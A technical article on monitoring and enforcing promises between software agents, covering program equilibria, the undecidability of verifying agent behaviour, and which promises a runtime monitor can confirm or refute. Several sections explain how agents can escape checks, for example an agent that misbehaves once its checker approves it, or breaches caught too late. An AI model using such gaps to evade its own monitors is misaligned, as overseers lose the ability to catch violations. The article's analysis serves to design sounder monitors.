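# Runtime monitoring and enforcement of cooperative commitments

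## Why cooperation cannot always be proved in advance

Runtime monitoring and enforcement is a way to make promises between software agents dependable. Someone watches what an agent does, compares it with what the agent promised, and attaches a consequence to any breach. The methods come from computer security, program verification and game theory, and they apply wherever two parties could both gain from a deal that each has a reason to break. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) count commitment among the basic capabilities that cooperation needs. In one of their examples, a driver may make room for a car that wants to cross several lanes, but only if that car commits to moving on rather than staying in the driver's lane.

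A trace is the sequence of actions recorded in a run. It is finite at any point but may keep growing forever. A monitor is a procedure that reads the trace as it grows and reports whether the promise has been broken, has been kept, or is still undecided. In escrow, a third party or a program holds an asset until a stated condition is met or a time limit passes. A smart contract is a program on a shared ledger that holds assets and moves them by fixed rules.

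In one respect, monitoring an agent is worse than knowing, before any dealings start, that it will keep its promise in every situation. This can be proved for some agents, but no method can prove or disprove it for every agent.

### Two agents exchanging favours

Agents A and B can do each other favours. A favour lowers the giver's payoff by 2 and raises the receiver's by 3. In each round, both agents choose at the same time whether to give or refuse. The table lists A's payoff first.

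| | B gives | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **A refuses** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If B gives, A gets 3 by refusing and 1 by giving. If B refuses, A gets 0 by refusing and −2 by giving. Refusing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so two agents who each follow their own interest get 0 each when they could have had 1 each. A promise never to refuse would solve the problem if the other side could rely on it.

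### Cooperation by reading source code

Software agents, unlike people, can read each other's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyzes how this changes the game. Each player submits a program, the programs can read each other's text, and each program then picks a move. Suppose both players submit the same short program, which gives if the other program's text is identical to its own and refuses otherwise. Both programs give, and both players get 1. A player who submits any other program is refused and can get at most 0, so neither player gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, and it produces cooperation in a single round, with no reputation at stake.

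His general theorem covers any payoffs that the players' strategies can produce, provided each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. In the favour game that minimum is 0, so unequal bargains also qualify. If A always gives and B gives with probability 0.8, A averages 0.4 and B averages 1.4, and a suitable pair of programs keeps both players to this bargain.

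Comparing programs letter by letter is fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, if someone adds a comment to one of two identical programs, the other refuses to cooperate. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but two programs that each begin by running the other never finish. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that simulate their opponents and find them relatively robust, because they treat opponents that act alike the same way.

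Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, took another way and used proof. Their agent FairBot gives if and only if there is a proof, in the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent gives to it. Two FairBots facing each other look like a stand-off, with each waiting for the other to commit. They in fact cooperate, and the argument is short:

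1. Let P be the statement that each of the two FairBots gives to the other.
2. If P has a proof, then each FairBot has the proof it is looking for, so each gives, and P is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the text of the two programs, so arithmetic can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any such system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P itself.
5. So a proof of P exists, and both FairBots give.

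Two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. Barasz and colleagues also call FairBot unexploitable, meaning that no opponent can get its cooperation while refusing to cooperate in return, as long as arithmetic proves nothing false. FairBot does cooperate with agents that cooperate unconditionally, which they regard as a waste. Their second agent, PrudentBot, avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would refuse to cooperate with an agent that always refuses. A practical version of FairBot would search all proofs up to some fixed length, and the result still holds if that length is large enough.

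These results hold for carefully chosen agents. Every program in Tennenholtz's programming language finishes, because the language has no loops. Barasz and colleagues use agents that choose their moves only by what can be proved about the opponent's behaviour, and an algorithm can work out how any two such agents will play. They note that it is easy to write a pair of agents outside this class whose outcome their proof systems cannot settle. A FairBot that meets such an opponent finds no proof that the opponent will cooperate, so it does not cooperate, even if the opponent would have. Barasz and colleagues also call the set-up artificial, chiefly because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code.

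### An agent that no general checker can settle

For any computer program M, we can build an agent that runs M from the beginning for n steps in round n. If M has halted by then, the agent refuses; otherwise it gives. Each round takes finite work, so the agent always moves eventually. If M never halts, the agent gives in every round. If M halts at step s, the agent gives before round s and refuses from then on. The agent therefore keeps the promise "never refuse" exactly when M runs for ever.

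Suppose there were a general checker, a program that reads any agent's code and correctly determines whether the agent will ever refuse. Applied to agents of this kind, it would reveal which programs halt, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. The argument assumes that a halting-checker exists and uses it to build a program G. G takes a program's text and uses the checker to determine whether that program halts when run on its own text. If the answer is yes, G loops forever, and if the answer is no, G stops. When G is run on its own text, the checker is therefore wrong whichever answer it gives.

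*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the same device, running M for n steps on the nth request, to show that no procedure can confirm, for every reliable program, that it will answer every request. For plain prohibitions, the paper uses a simpler program that runs M and does the forbidden thing only after M halts. This construction would not work for favours, because if M never halts, the agent never grants any.

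The difficulty extends beyond favours. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies this to the promise that an agent "stays within its refund limit". *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies it to agents made from a language model and a general computing device. Its central example is an agent that asks the device to run one program and, once that program returns, asks it to run a dangerous one. The agent does harm exactly when the first program halts, so predicting whether the agent will do harm is as hard as predicting whether that program will halt.

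M can also be a simple program. Pérez-Acle describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and misbehaves at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, says that no such number exists. A favour-giving version would test one even number per round. There is no known counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so at one round a second this agent would keep giving for more than 60 billion years. Nobody can currently prove whether it will always keep its promise.

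A cautious checker, one that may stay silent but never approves a bad agent, cannot approve every honest agent. For any such checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for its own approval by the checker and misbehaves if it finds it. In the favours setting, the agent gives in each round while searching a little further for its own certificate, and refuses once it finds one. Approving this agent would therefore be a mistake, so a cautious checker never does, and the agent never refuses. The agent is honest, and its code is about as long as the checker's.

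Many agents can still be proved cooperative in advance, including one whose whole program is "give" and many less trivial ones. A limit on running time makes the question decidable for every agent, since the checker can run the agent up to the limit, but checking can take a long time. Pérez-Acle shows that an always-correct checker must spend roughly the whole time limit on some programs, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of the verdict. Franco and Gershenson find that with bounded context, values and running time, their question is decidable but PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for those.

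Hard cases are also rare among programs that nobody designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% broke a simple prohibition. Watching for 8 steps missed up to 30.2% of the offenders at the longest program length. Watching for 32 steps missed at most 0.2%, and watching for 128 missed none. However, he does not offer these programs as a model of deployed agents, and they are probably the wrong population for studying commitments. Whoever writes an agent for the favour game has a motive to hide a refusal, since a refusal that goes through yields 3, compared with 1 for honesty.

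A better reply to the impossibility result is that B need not judge every agent. It can deal only with agents that supply a checkable proof that they will cooperate, and reject the rest. Pérez-Acle gives examples of deployed systems that work this way, including the eBPF verifier, which admits an extension to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove the extension safe. However, B also rejects honest partners, in principle infinitely many of them. This approach is the right one when agents are simple enough to come with proofs, but it is much less promising for agents that can use a general-purpose computer, like those Franco and Gershenson analyse.

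### Checking, watching and rewriting

A monitor can check the agent built around M without access to M or the agent's code. It reports "undecided" after every favour and "broken" at the first refusal. If M never halts, the monitor reports "undecided" for ever, because no number of favours rules out a refusal in the next round.

The monitor detects a breach only after it has happened. Suppose M halts at step s, and B gives every round until the monitor reports the breach, then stops dealing. B earns 1 in each of the first s − 1 rounds and loses 2 in round s, for a total of s − 3. A breach in round 1 or 2 therefore leaves B worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other.

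*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares checking and monitoring in general with a third method, rewriting the program before it runs. In the paper's model, an untrusted program produces a trace of observable events, and a policy divides all programs into those that satisfy it and those that do not.

A check made before a program runs must answer yes or no in finite time, so almost by definition such checks cover exactly the decidable policies. "Terminates within 100 steps" is decidable because the checker can try every input the program could read in that time, but "never terminates" is undecidable.

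A monitor can do anything a check can do, by running the check as soon as the program loads, and it can also enforce some policies that no check can. For example, no check can decide for all programs whether they will ever write to the boot sector of a disk, but a monitor can prevent such writes by intervening when a program is about to make one. However, a monitor can enforce a policy only if some procedure would detect, in finite time, each program that violates it, even if that procedure runs forever on programs that comply.

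Earlier work had treated this upper limit as exact. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that monitors that see only the steps of the current run, and stop it when it is about to go wrong, can enforce only safety properties. These are promises whose every breach shows in some finite part of the trace. Schneider noted that not all safety properties have such a monitor. Mahesh Viswanathan then added the requirement that the monitor's test be computable. Hamlen and colleagues showed that the resulting class was too large, for two reasons.

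A monitor can only use the interventions it has. If it can only stop a program, it cannot enforce a policy that the program must never stop. Likewise, in the favour game, shutting A down the moment it refuses does not produce a favour for B.

Timing can also prevent a monitor from enforcing a policy. Hamlen and colleagues imagine a service that lends a resource to programs and cannot take it back. The policy requires that a program announce it has finished with the resource only if that is true. A monitor can detect when a program uses the resource after this announcement, but by then the service may have lent the resource to someone else. To detect a false announcement immediately, the monitor would have to predict whether the program will use the resource again, which is the halting problem again. The old definition counted this policy as enforceable because every violation can eventually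 be detected, even if detection comes too late to prevent the harm.

Their corrected boundary is the set of policies that fall within the old upper limit and that program rewriting can also enforce. A rewriter must turn every program into one that satisfies the policy, and must leave the behaviour of programs that already satisfied it essentially unchanged. Rewriting can build a monitor into the program it watches. The two conditions then apply to the program and monitor together, so a monitor whose own intervention breaks the policy no longer counts as enforcing it.

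Rewriting can also enforce some policies that no monitor can. For example, a policy may require a program to behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file did not exist. A monitor would have to compare the actual run with one that never took place. A rewriter avoids the comparison by altering the program so that directory listings leave the file out. A rewriter with access to A's code could likewise replace every refusal with a favour. This would leave an agent that never refuses unaffected and make the agent built around M honest, without anyone having to find out whether M halts. However, it requires control of A's code, which B will seldom have.

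By relying on a monitor, B mainly loses the assurance a proof gives about every possible run before any harm occurs, since a monitor covers only the current run so far. Hamlen and colleagues add that a monitor may signal a breach arbitrarily late and on only some runs, that recovery may then require undoing half-finished work, and that the extra checks usually slow the program down. *Intent-Driven Computing* treats the late signal as the main objection to monitors, since the damage may already be done.

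A monitor also changes what B has to trust. With a proof, B relies on the proof checker, the logic behind it, and A actually running the code that B was shown. With a monitor, A's code no longer matters, but B has to trust the monitor, which can be a very small program. Schneider describes monitors as simple machines with a set of states and a list of permitted moves between them. His example rule, that a program may send no messages after it has read a file, takes two states. "Never refuse" takes one, with a permitted move for every event except a refusal. Proof methods that fail for agents in general can handle a program of that size, so B can have the monitor verified even when A can't be. This doesn't verify the record of favours given and refused, and an error in that record can make the monitor's verdict wrong.

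## Which promises a monitor can judge

A monitor for "never refuse" can report a breach, but it can never report that the agent has kept the promise. For some other promises, a monitor can report that the promise was kept but can never report a breach. For others, it reports "undecided" for as long as it runs, even with a complete and correct record. Which case applies depends on the wording of the promise, so two agents can work it out before they make a deal.

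Suppose B makes the promises and A runs the monitor. We extend the favour game so that an agent stays idle in any round when it owes no favour. The trace records whether each agent gives, refuses or stays idle in each round. For now, we assume that the rounds never end and that the monitor sees every move.

### Good and bad prefixes

A monitor's reports of "broken" and "kept" are final, so the monitor can report "broken" only if every possible continuation of the finite trace so far breaks the promise. Such a trace is called a bad prefix. The monitor can report "kept" only after a good prefix, which is a finite trace whose every possible continuation keeps the promise.

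*P* is the set of infinite traces that satisfy a promise, and *uw* is a finite trace *u* followed by an infinite continuation *w*.

- *P* is a safety property if every trace outside *P* starts with some *u* such that *uw* is outside *P* for every *w*. Every breach then shows up as a bad prefix.
- *P* is a co-safety property if every trace in *P* starts with some *u* such that *uw* is in *P* for every *w*. Every fulfilment then shows up as a good prefix.
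- *P* is a liveness property if for every *u* there is some *w* such that *uw* is in *P*. There are then no bad prefixes at all.

The negation of a safety property is a co-safety property, and vice versa, but liveness is not the opposite of either. A liveness property has no bad prefixes and may or may not have good ones, so a promise can be both a liveness property and a co-safety property.

In 1985 Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, prove it again by way of good and bad prefixes. For a promise *P*, the argument comes to this:

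1. Let *S* be the set of traces that never pass through a bad prefix for *P*. All of *P* lies in *S*. *S* is a safety property, because a trace outside *S* starts with a bad prefix, and every other continuation of that prefix is outside *S* too.
2. Let *L* be the set of traces that are in *P* or outside *S*.
3. *L* is a liveness property. Take any finite trace *u*. If some continuation of *u* is in *P*, it is also in *L*. If none is, *u* is a bad prefix, so all its continuations are outside *S* and hence in *L*.
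4. A trace in both *S* and *L* must be in *P*, and every trace in *P* is in both. So *P* is the conjunction of *S* and *L*.

(Strictly, Amjad and colleagues prove the dual result, that every property is the union of a co-safety property and a property without good prefixes, and then take complements.) *S* is the part of the promise that A can monitor, because every breach of *S* can be detected after finitely many rounds. If B breaks only *L*, the monitor never observes enough to report a breach.

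### Always and eventually

Researchers usually write promises for a monitor in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G *p* means that *p* holds now and at every later point. F *p* means that *p* holds now or at some later point. With ¬ for "not", "never refuse" becomes G ¬refuse and "give at least once" becomes F give.

The order of combined operators matters. GF *p* means that at every point *p* holds then or later, so it holds infinitely often. FG *p* means that from some point on, *p* always holds.

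A monitor can work directly on such a formula by using formula progression, which rewrites the promise after each round into what B still has to do. F give stays the same while B refuses or idles, and becomes "true" once B gives. G ¬refuse stays the same until B refuses, and then becomes "false". If B has promised to answer every favour, an unanswered favour from A changes the promise to "give at some point, and go on answering every favour". When B gives, it changes back to the original promise, so the formula alternates between these two forms and never becomes "true" or "false".

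Amjad and colleagues prove that formula progression gives exactly the right verdicts if the monitor detects every formula that is true or false on logical grounds alone. Detecting all of these formulas can be slow, and a monitor that uses faster simplifications may reach some verdicts late.

### Six promises by B

Under the promise *never refuse*, the first refusal is a bad prefix, so the monitor catches every breach. No finite trace is a good prefix, as with the agent built around the program M.

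If B promises to *give at least once*, A can tell when B has kept the promise but can never prove a breach. The rounds up to and including the first favour form a good prefix, because nothing B does later can undo that favour. Even after a million rounds without a favour, B may still give in the next one.

*Answer every favour eventually* requires that whenever A gives, B gives in the same round or a later one. A monitor can never reach a verdict on this promise. After any finite trace, B can still keep it by giving in every later round, but B breaks it if A gives in the next round and B gives neither then nor later. Amjad and colleagues discuss the same pattern as requests and acknowledgements, which are common in software, and conclude that no run-time monitor will ever be useful for it.

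A monitor also can't judge the promise to *refuse only finitely often* from any finite trace. B may have refused a thousand times and never refuse again, or it may have never refused and then refuse in every round from tomorrow.

If B promises never to refuse and to give at least once, a refusal proves a breach. B also breaks the promise by staying idle for ever, but no finite trace can show this, since B could still give later. Nor can the monitor confirm that B has kept the promise, because B may refuse after any number of favours. This promise differs from "never refuse" only because B can be idle. If B had to give or refuse in every round, never refusing would mean always giving, and the two promises would be the same. Whether a monitor can judge a promise therefore depends partly on which events are possible.

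If B promises to *copy the partner's last move*, then whenever a favour is due from B, it does what A did the last time one was due from A. The monitor has to store only A's last move, and the run up to the first mismatch is a bad prefix. The monitor cannot confirm this promise either, because a mismatch may always come later. The promise suits B better than "never refuse" because it lets B refuse if A refused last time, and it is no harder to check.

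| Promise | Formula | Provable breaches | Provable fulfilments | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuse | G ¬refuse | All | None | Safety |
| Give at least once | F give | None | All | Co-safety and liveness |
| Answer every favour eventually | G (A gives → F B gives) | None | None | Liveness |
| Refuse only finitely often | FG ¬refuse | None | None | Liveness |
| Never refuse, and give at least once | G ¬refuse and F give | Some | None | None of the three |
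| Copy the partner's last move | G (B's move matches A's last) | All | None | Safety |

Monitors can judge some liveness properties, so the common summary that they can handle safety properties but that liveness properties "cannot be monitored" is only partly right. "Give at least once" is a liveness promise, and the monitor confirms it as soon as B keeps it. The monitor can never reach either verdict on "answer every favour eventually", because that promise repeats its demand without end. Part of the confusion comes from the informal description of liveness as "something good eventually happens". Amjad and colleagues point out that co-safety would also be a reasonable way to make that idea precise, and that some work defines liveness that way.

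A monitor can never confirm the safety promise that B never refuses, because B could still refuse later. If a contract returns B's deposit only after that confirmation, B will never get it back. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, describe a similar problem in ordinary software, where developers waste effort writing code to respond to verdicts that can never occur. Their tool reports for each promise whether a monitor can confirm it, refute it, both or neither. They tested it on 97 standard formulas and six of their own.

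The tool also catches slips in wording. In terms of favours, one example is the difference between "if A gives in round 1, B gives before it refuses" and "whenever A gives, B gives before it next refuses". The formulas differ by a single G, and the usual definition counts both as monitorable. But the monitor can confirm or refute the promise about round 1, and can only refute the general one. The general promise still improves on "answer every favour eventually", because A can prove a breach if B refuses while it still owes an answer. With an explicit deadline, A can also prove a breach if B merely waits past it.

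### How much to demand of a monitor

Researchers disagree about which promises to call monitorable. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) sorts the competing definitions by how much each requires of the monitor. Fewer promises qualify under the stricter definitions.

| Demand | What the monitor must do | Which of B's promises qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Never give a wrong verdict | All six |
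| Informative | Also reach a verdict on at least one trace | All except "answer every favour eventually" and "refuse only finitely often" |
| Persistently informative | Also have a verdict within reach after every finite trace | The same four |
| Partially complete | Also catch every breach, or confirm every fulfilment | "Never refuse", "give at least once" and "copy the partner's last move" |
| Complete | Catch every breach and confirm every fulfilment | None |

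Soundness alone is not enough to make a monitor useful, since a monitor that always reports "undecided" is sound for every promise. Partial completeness matches the classes defined above. Aceto and colleagues prove that a monitor can catch every breach exactly when the promise is a safety property, and can confirm every fulfilment exactly when the promise is a co-safety property.

None of the six promises separates informative from persistently informative monitors, but another promise does. Suppose B promises to give before it ever refuses or, failing that, to give infinitely often. If B gives first, the monitor reports "kept". If B refuses first, B keeps the promise only by giving infinitely often, which the monitor can never confirm or rule out. Chen and colleagues propose switching off a monitor once it can no longer reach a verdict, which they detect by working out which verdicts are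 still reachable from each of its states. A system that runs a separate monitor for every pair of agents could avoid a lot of unnecessary monitoring this way.

The favour game has no complete monitors because a complete monitor exists only for promises that nobody can break or that nobody can keep. This follows from letting traces be finite or infinite, as Aceto and colleagues do because a run may stop at any point. A run that stops before round 1 has an empty trace, which either keeps the promise or breaks it. If it keeps the promise, a complete monitor must report "kept" before anything has happened. That report is final, so the monitor gives it on every longer trace too, and since the monitor is sound, every trace keeps the promise. If the empty trace breaks the promise, the same reasoning shows that every trace breaks it.

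The result changes if runs never stop. Round 1 is then certain to take place, so a complete monitor for "give in round 1" can wait for it. Amjad and colleagues show that, with infinite traces, complete monitors exist for exactly those promises that are both safety and co-safety properties. If every run ends and the monitor can see the end, all promises become monitorable. A could then hold B to "give at least once" by checking the record after the last round. Which promises A can monitor therefore depends on whether it can assume that the dealings never stop, or at least that it will notice when they do.

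Definitions of monitorability differ most sharply on promises like "never refuse, and give at least once". In 2006 Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability for a promise together with a finite trace. The promise is monitorable after that trace if some finite extension is a good or a bad prefix. Later authors adapted this definition to promises alone in two ways. Most require the condition to hold after every finite trace, which amounts to requiring a persistently informative monitor. Aceto and colleagues think Pnueli and Zaks meant only that it should hold after some finite trace, which amounts to requiring an informative monitor. "Never refuse, and give at least once" is monitorable on either reading, because a refusal is always possible and would always break the promise. It is not monitorable under the definitions of Schneider, of Viswanathan and Kim, and of an earlier paper by Aceto's group,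 because these admit only safety properties.

These authors agree that the monitor will catch a B that refuses and will never catch a B that idles for ever. The risk is that A reads "monitorable" in a tool's manual as a guarantee that the monitor will detect every breach, when the tool's designers meant something weaker. Aceto and colleagues write that a monitor can recognise some satisfactions of such a promise as well as some violations, but by their own definition it can recognise only violations, since a later refusal is always possible. A's best course is probably to split the promise in two, with one monitor that looks for a refusal and another that reports B's first favour, so that A always knows whether each half is still open.

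Some researchers drop the requirement that verdicts be final. Their monitors add two provisional reports, "kept so far" and "broken so far", which describe how matters would stand if the run ended now. For "answer every favour eventually", the monitor would report "broken so far" whenever B owes A an answer, which may well be useful to A. But provisional reports can be nearly meaningless. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that flashes on and off for ever, and so satisfies "on infinitely often". The provisional verdict flips with every flash and depends only on when the observer stops looking. A penalty based on such a verdict would favour whichever agent chose when to inspect.

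### Contracts with several clauses

Real agreements contain more than one promise. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), use the more common definition of monitorability, which requires that every finite trace can be extended until it reaches a verdict. On this definition, if two promises are monitorable, so are their negations and their conjunction, and therefore also "one or the other". Amjad and colleagues explain that any finite trace can be extended until it settles one of the two promises. If that promise is broken, so is the conjunction. If it is kept, the trace can be extended further until it settles the other promise, which also settles the conjunction. A contract that combines any finite number of safety and co-safety clauses with "and", "or" and "not" is therefore monitorable.

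Infinitely many monitorable clauses can combine into a promise that is not monitorable. For example, "give at least once", "give at least twice" and so on are each monitorable, but together they require B to give infinitely often, which is not monitorable.

It also fails if A requires only that a verdict be possible on some trace. Suppose a contract has the clauses "A gives in round 2, or B gives infinitely often" and "A does not give in round 2, or B gives infinitely often". After round 2, the monitor can confirm whichever clause A's action satisfied. But A's action cannot satisfy both, so B can keep the whole contract only by giving infinitely often, which the monitor can never judge. This is a good reason to prefer the stricter definition when drafting.

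Separate monitors for separate clauses can also miss a verdict that the whole contract already has. "B gives at least once, or there is a round in which B does not give" is true of every run, so a monitor can report "kept" at the outset, even though each half is undecided before round 1. For another contract made of two undecided halves, the correct report may be "undecided". Earlier researchers concluded from such cases that no one could derive the meaning of a compound promise from the verdicts on its parts. Amjad and colleagues derive it from more than the verdicts. They assign to each part the full set of traces that settle it, take the union of these sets, and then add every finite trace whose continuations all fall inside that union. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle, in more than 2,900 lines of code.

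A program can decide whether a promise in temporal logic is monitorable, although no program can decide whether an arbitrary agent will keep a promise. Bollig reports that checking monitorability may take a lot of memory, and the known upper bound is exponential in the length of the formula. The check should be practical for a contract of a few clauses, and A needs to run it only once.

The verdicts in the table are also based on the assumption that B might do anything next. Bollig treats this as a special case and defines monitorability relative to a model of the observed system. In one of his examples, every possible run contains exactly one of two events, an error or a harmless signal. Once the signal occurs, a monitor can confirm that no error ever will, which no monitor could do for an unknown system. Likewise, A may have a proof that B's program never refuses once it has given twice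 in a row. The proof is too weak to establish cooperation by itself, but if B gives twice in a row without having refused before, A's monitor could then report "never refuse" as kept instead of leaving it undecided forever.

### Promises about more than one run

B may also promise to treat all its partners alike, meaning that if two partners have made the same moves up to some round, B makes the same move towards both in the next round. Suppose A and another agent, C, both give in rounds 1 and 2. B gives to both in those rounds, but in round 3 it gives to C and refuses to give to A, so the two traces together prove a breach.

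Neither trace alone shows whether B treats its partners equally, because B might refuse everyone in round 3 or give to everyone. In fact, no set of permitted traces can express equal treatment. The set would have to contain both the trace with the refusal and the trace with three favours, since an even-handed B could produce either one with every partner. But then a B that refuses A and gives to C would produce only permitted traces while breaking its promise.

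In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) called promises of this kind hyperproperties. A whole set of traces keeps or breaks a hyperproperty, whereas a single trace can keep or break an ordinary property. Their examples include service level agreements and secure information flow, which requires that secret inputs not affect what an outsider sees. They also extend safety and liveness to hyperproperties and show that, as with ordinary properties, every hyperproperty is the conjunction of a safety part and a liveness part.

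*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) extends the theory of monitoring from a single finite trace to a finite set of them. A promise of equal treatment then resembles "never refuse" in that a monitor can prove a breach but not fulfilment. Two traces can be enough to prove unequal treatment, but however many the monitor has seen, the next partner may be treated differently.

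Equal treatment takes more work to monitor than an ordinary promise, however. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives algorithms for three cases: a fixed number of runs side by side, runs that arrive one after another up to a limit, and runs that keep arriving without limit. B's partners may keep arriving, and the monitor has to compare each new one with all the earlier ones. A monitor for an ordinary promise can discard a trace once it has judged it, but as *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains, a monitor for a hyperproperty has to evaluate old and new traces together. Its memory may grow with every partner B has had if the promise is equal treatment, whereas a monitor for "never refuse" needs only a single state.

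If one monitor sees all of B's dealings in a single log, with each move labelled by partner, it can treat the log as one long trace and check equal treatment as an ordinary safety property. In practice, A usually sees only its own dealings with B, so A and C have to pool their records before either can prove that B treated them differently. If B chooses its moves at random, a difference between their traces doesn't show that B favours either of them. A monitor needs statistics to judge a promise of equal treatment on average.

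Even with a shared log, a monitor cannot judge some promises that compare partners. Suppose B promises never to single anyone out, meaning that for every partner it refuses, there is another partner whom it refuses after the same moves. If A is the only partner B has refused so far after a given sequence of moves, B may still refuse another partner after the same moves, so A cannot prove a breach. B may also single out a future partner, so the monitor cannot confirm the promise either. The monitor can do neither because the promise combines "for every run" with "there is a run", much as "answer every favour eventually" combines "always" with "eventually".

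*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) offers a way round this for some promises. Whoever writes the specification also supplies functions that construct the comparison runs, and the monitor calls these functions while it observes the real runs. Such monitors can handle certain hyperproperties that combine "for every run" with "there is a run", including opacity, which requires that an observer can never be sure a secret event took place. In the paper's tests, constructed runs could also make violations much quicker to detect. To monitor B's promise this way, A and B would have to agree beforehand on a function that constructs the run of a comparable partner for each refused partner.

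## Replacing “eventually” with a deadline

If B promises only to answer every favour eventually, A can never prove a breach, because B may still answer in a later round. The usual remedy is a deadline, such as a promise that whenever A gives, B will give in the same round or in one of the next *k*. B breaks this promise only if A gives in some round *t* and B gives in none of the rounds from *t* to *t* + *k*. The trace up to round *t* + *k* then contains the whole breach, and nothing B does later can undo it. Every breach therefore has a bad prefix, so the promise is a safety property.

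Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, contrast the same two promises in terms of requests and grants. They also give a test that needs only the formula, written in a temporal logic whose operators can carry time limits. For formulas built from F and G, the test is to rewrite each G *p* that has no time limit as ¬F¬*p*, then count the negations that apply to each F without a limit. A monitor can catch every breach if every count is odd, and can confirm every fulfilment if every count is even.

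"Answer every favour eventually" becomes ¬F(A gives and ¬F B gives). The first F is under one negation and the second is under two, so the formula fails both tests. If the second F has a deadline, it no longer counts. That leaves only the first F, which is under an odd number of negations, so a monitor can catch every breach.

A promise to answer one particular favour within *k* rounds has no unlimited operators, so a monitor can catch every breach and confirm every fulfilment. This solves the problem of the deposit that B never gets back, because B can post a separate deposit for each favour and recover it as soon as B answers that favour.

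### A monitor that counts rounds

For *k* = 3, the monitor needs five states. In "clear", B owes nothing. The states 3, 2 and 1 record how many rounds B has left to answer A's oldest unanswered favour. Once the monitor enters "broken", it stays there. The table gives the state after each round, and "does not give" covers both refusing and staying idle.

| State before the round | B gives | A gives, B does not | Neither gives |
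|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 3 | Clear |
| 3 | Clear | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Clear | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Clear | Broken | Broken |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

For any *k* of at least 1, the same design takes *k* + 2 states. Here it runs on two short traces:

| Round | First trace | State after | Second trace | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A gives | 3 | A gives | 3 |
| 2 | Neither gives | 2 | Neither gives | 2 |
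| 3 | B gives | Clear | A gives | 1 |
| 4 | Both give | Clear | Neither gives | Broken |
| 5 | Neither gives | Clear | B gives | Broken |

If both agents stay idle after round 5 of the first trace, B has kept its promise. In round 4 of the second trace, B misses the deadline for A's first favour, and its favour in round 5 comes too late. A's second favour, in round 3, does not restart the count, because then A could never prove a breach while it kept doing favours.

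The wording still has a gap, because one favour from B answers everything A has given so far. Suppose A gives in rounds 1 to 4 and B gives only in round 4. B has kept the promise, but A has given up 8 and received 3. The contract can instead require B to answer each favour separately, starting with the oldest. The monitor must then store, for each of the last *k* rounds, whether A gave a favour that is still unanswered. That takes up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> states plus "broken", or nine for *k* = 3. Alternatively, A can keep the simpler monitor and give nothing more until B has answered.

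### Why the contract must state the number

B might promise only to answer every favour within some fixed number of rounds, without saying what the number is. This is still stronger than "eventually". If B takes one round to answer the first favour, two to answer the second, and so on, it answers every favour, but no fixed number of rounds covers all its delays.

The vaguer promise is still just as impossible to monitor, for the same reason. After any finite trace, B can still keep its longest delay finite by giving to A in every later round, or it can never return A's next favour.

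*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) explains the difference by assigning each infinite trace a number, its longest delay. If someone wrongly claims that this number is at most 3, a finite part of the trace will refute the claim, because B will have kept A waiting for a fourth round. But no finite part can refute the claim that the number is infinite. A monitor can therefore report the longest delay so far, which can only rise, but it can't give A an upper limit, so the contract has to set one.

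### Choosing the deadline

A's patience limits how large *k* can be. Suppose both agents value a payoff one round later at 0.9 of its value now. If A gives now and B answers *k* rounds later, A loses 2 and gains 3 × 0.9<sup>*k*</sup> in present value. Giving first is worthwhile for A only if 3 × 0.9<sup>*k*</sup> is at least 2, which holds for *k* up to 3.

A should also expect B to wait until the deadline. B gains 3 at once and gives up 2 later, and each round of delay reduces the present value of that loss by a tenth.

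| Rounds until B answers | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 1.54 |
| 4 | −0.03 | 1.69 |

The joint gain falls from 2.00 with no delay to 1.73 with a delay of three rounds, so waiting helps B by less than it hurts A. If B can always answer at once, the best deadline for the pair is *k* = 0. The largest *k* that A can accept rises with the discount factor, from one round at 0.8 to 40 at 0.99.

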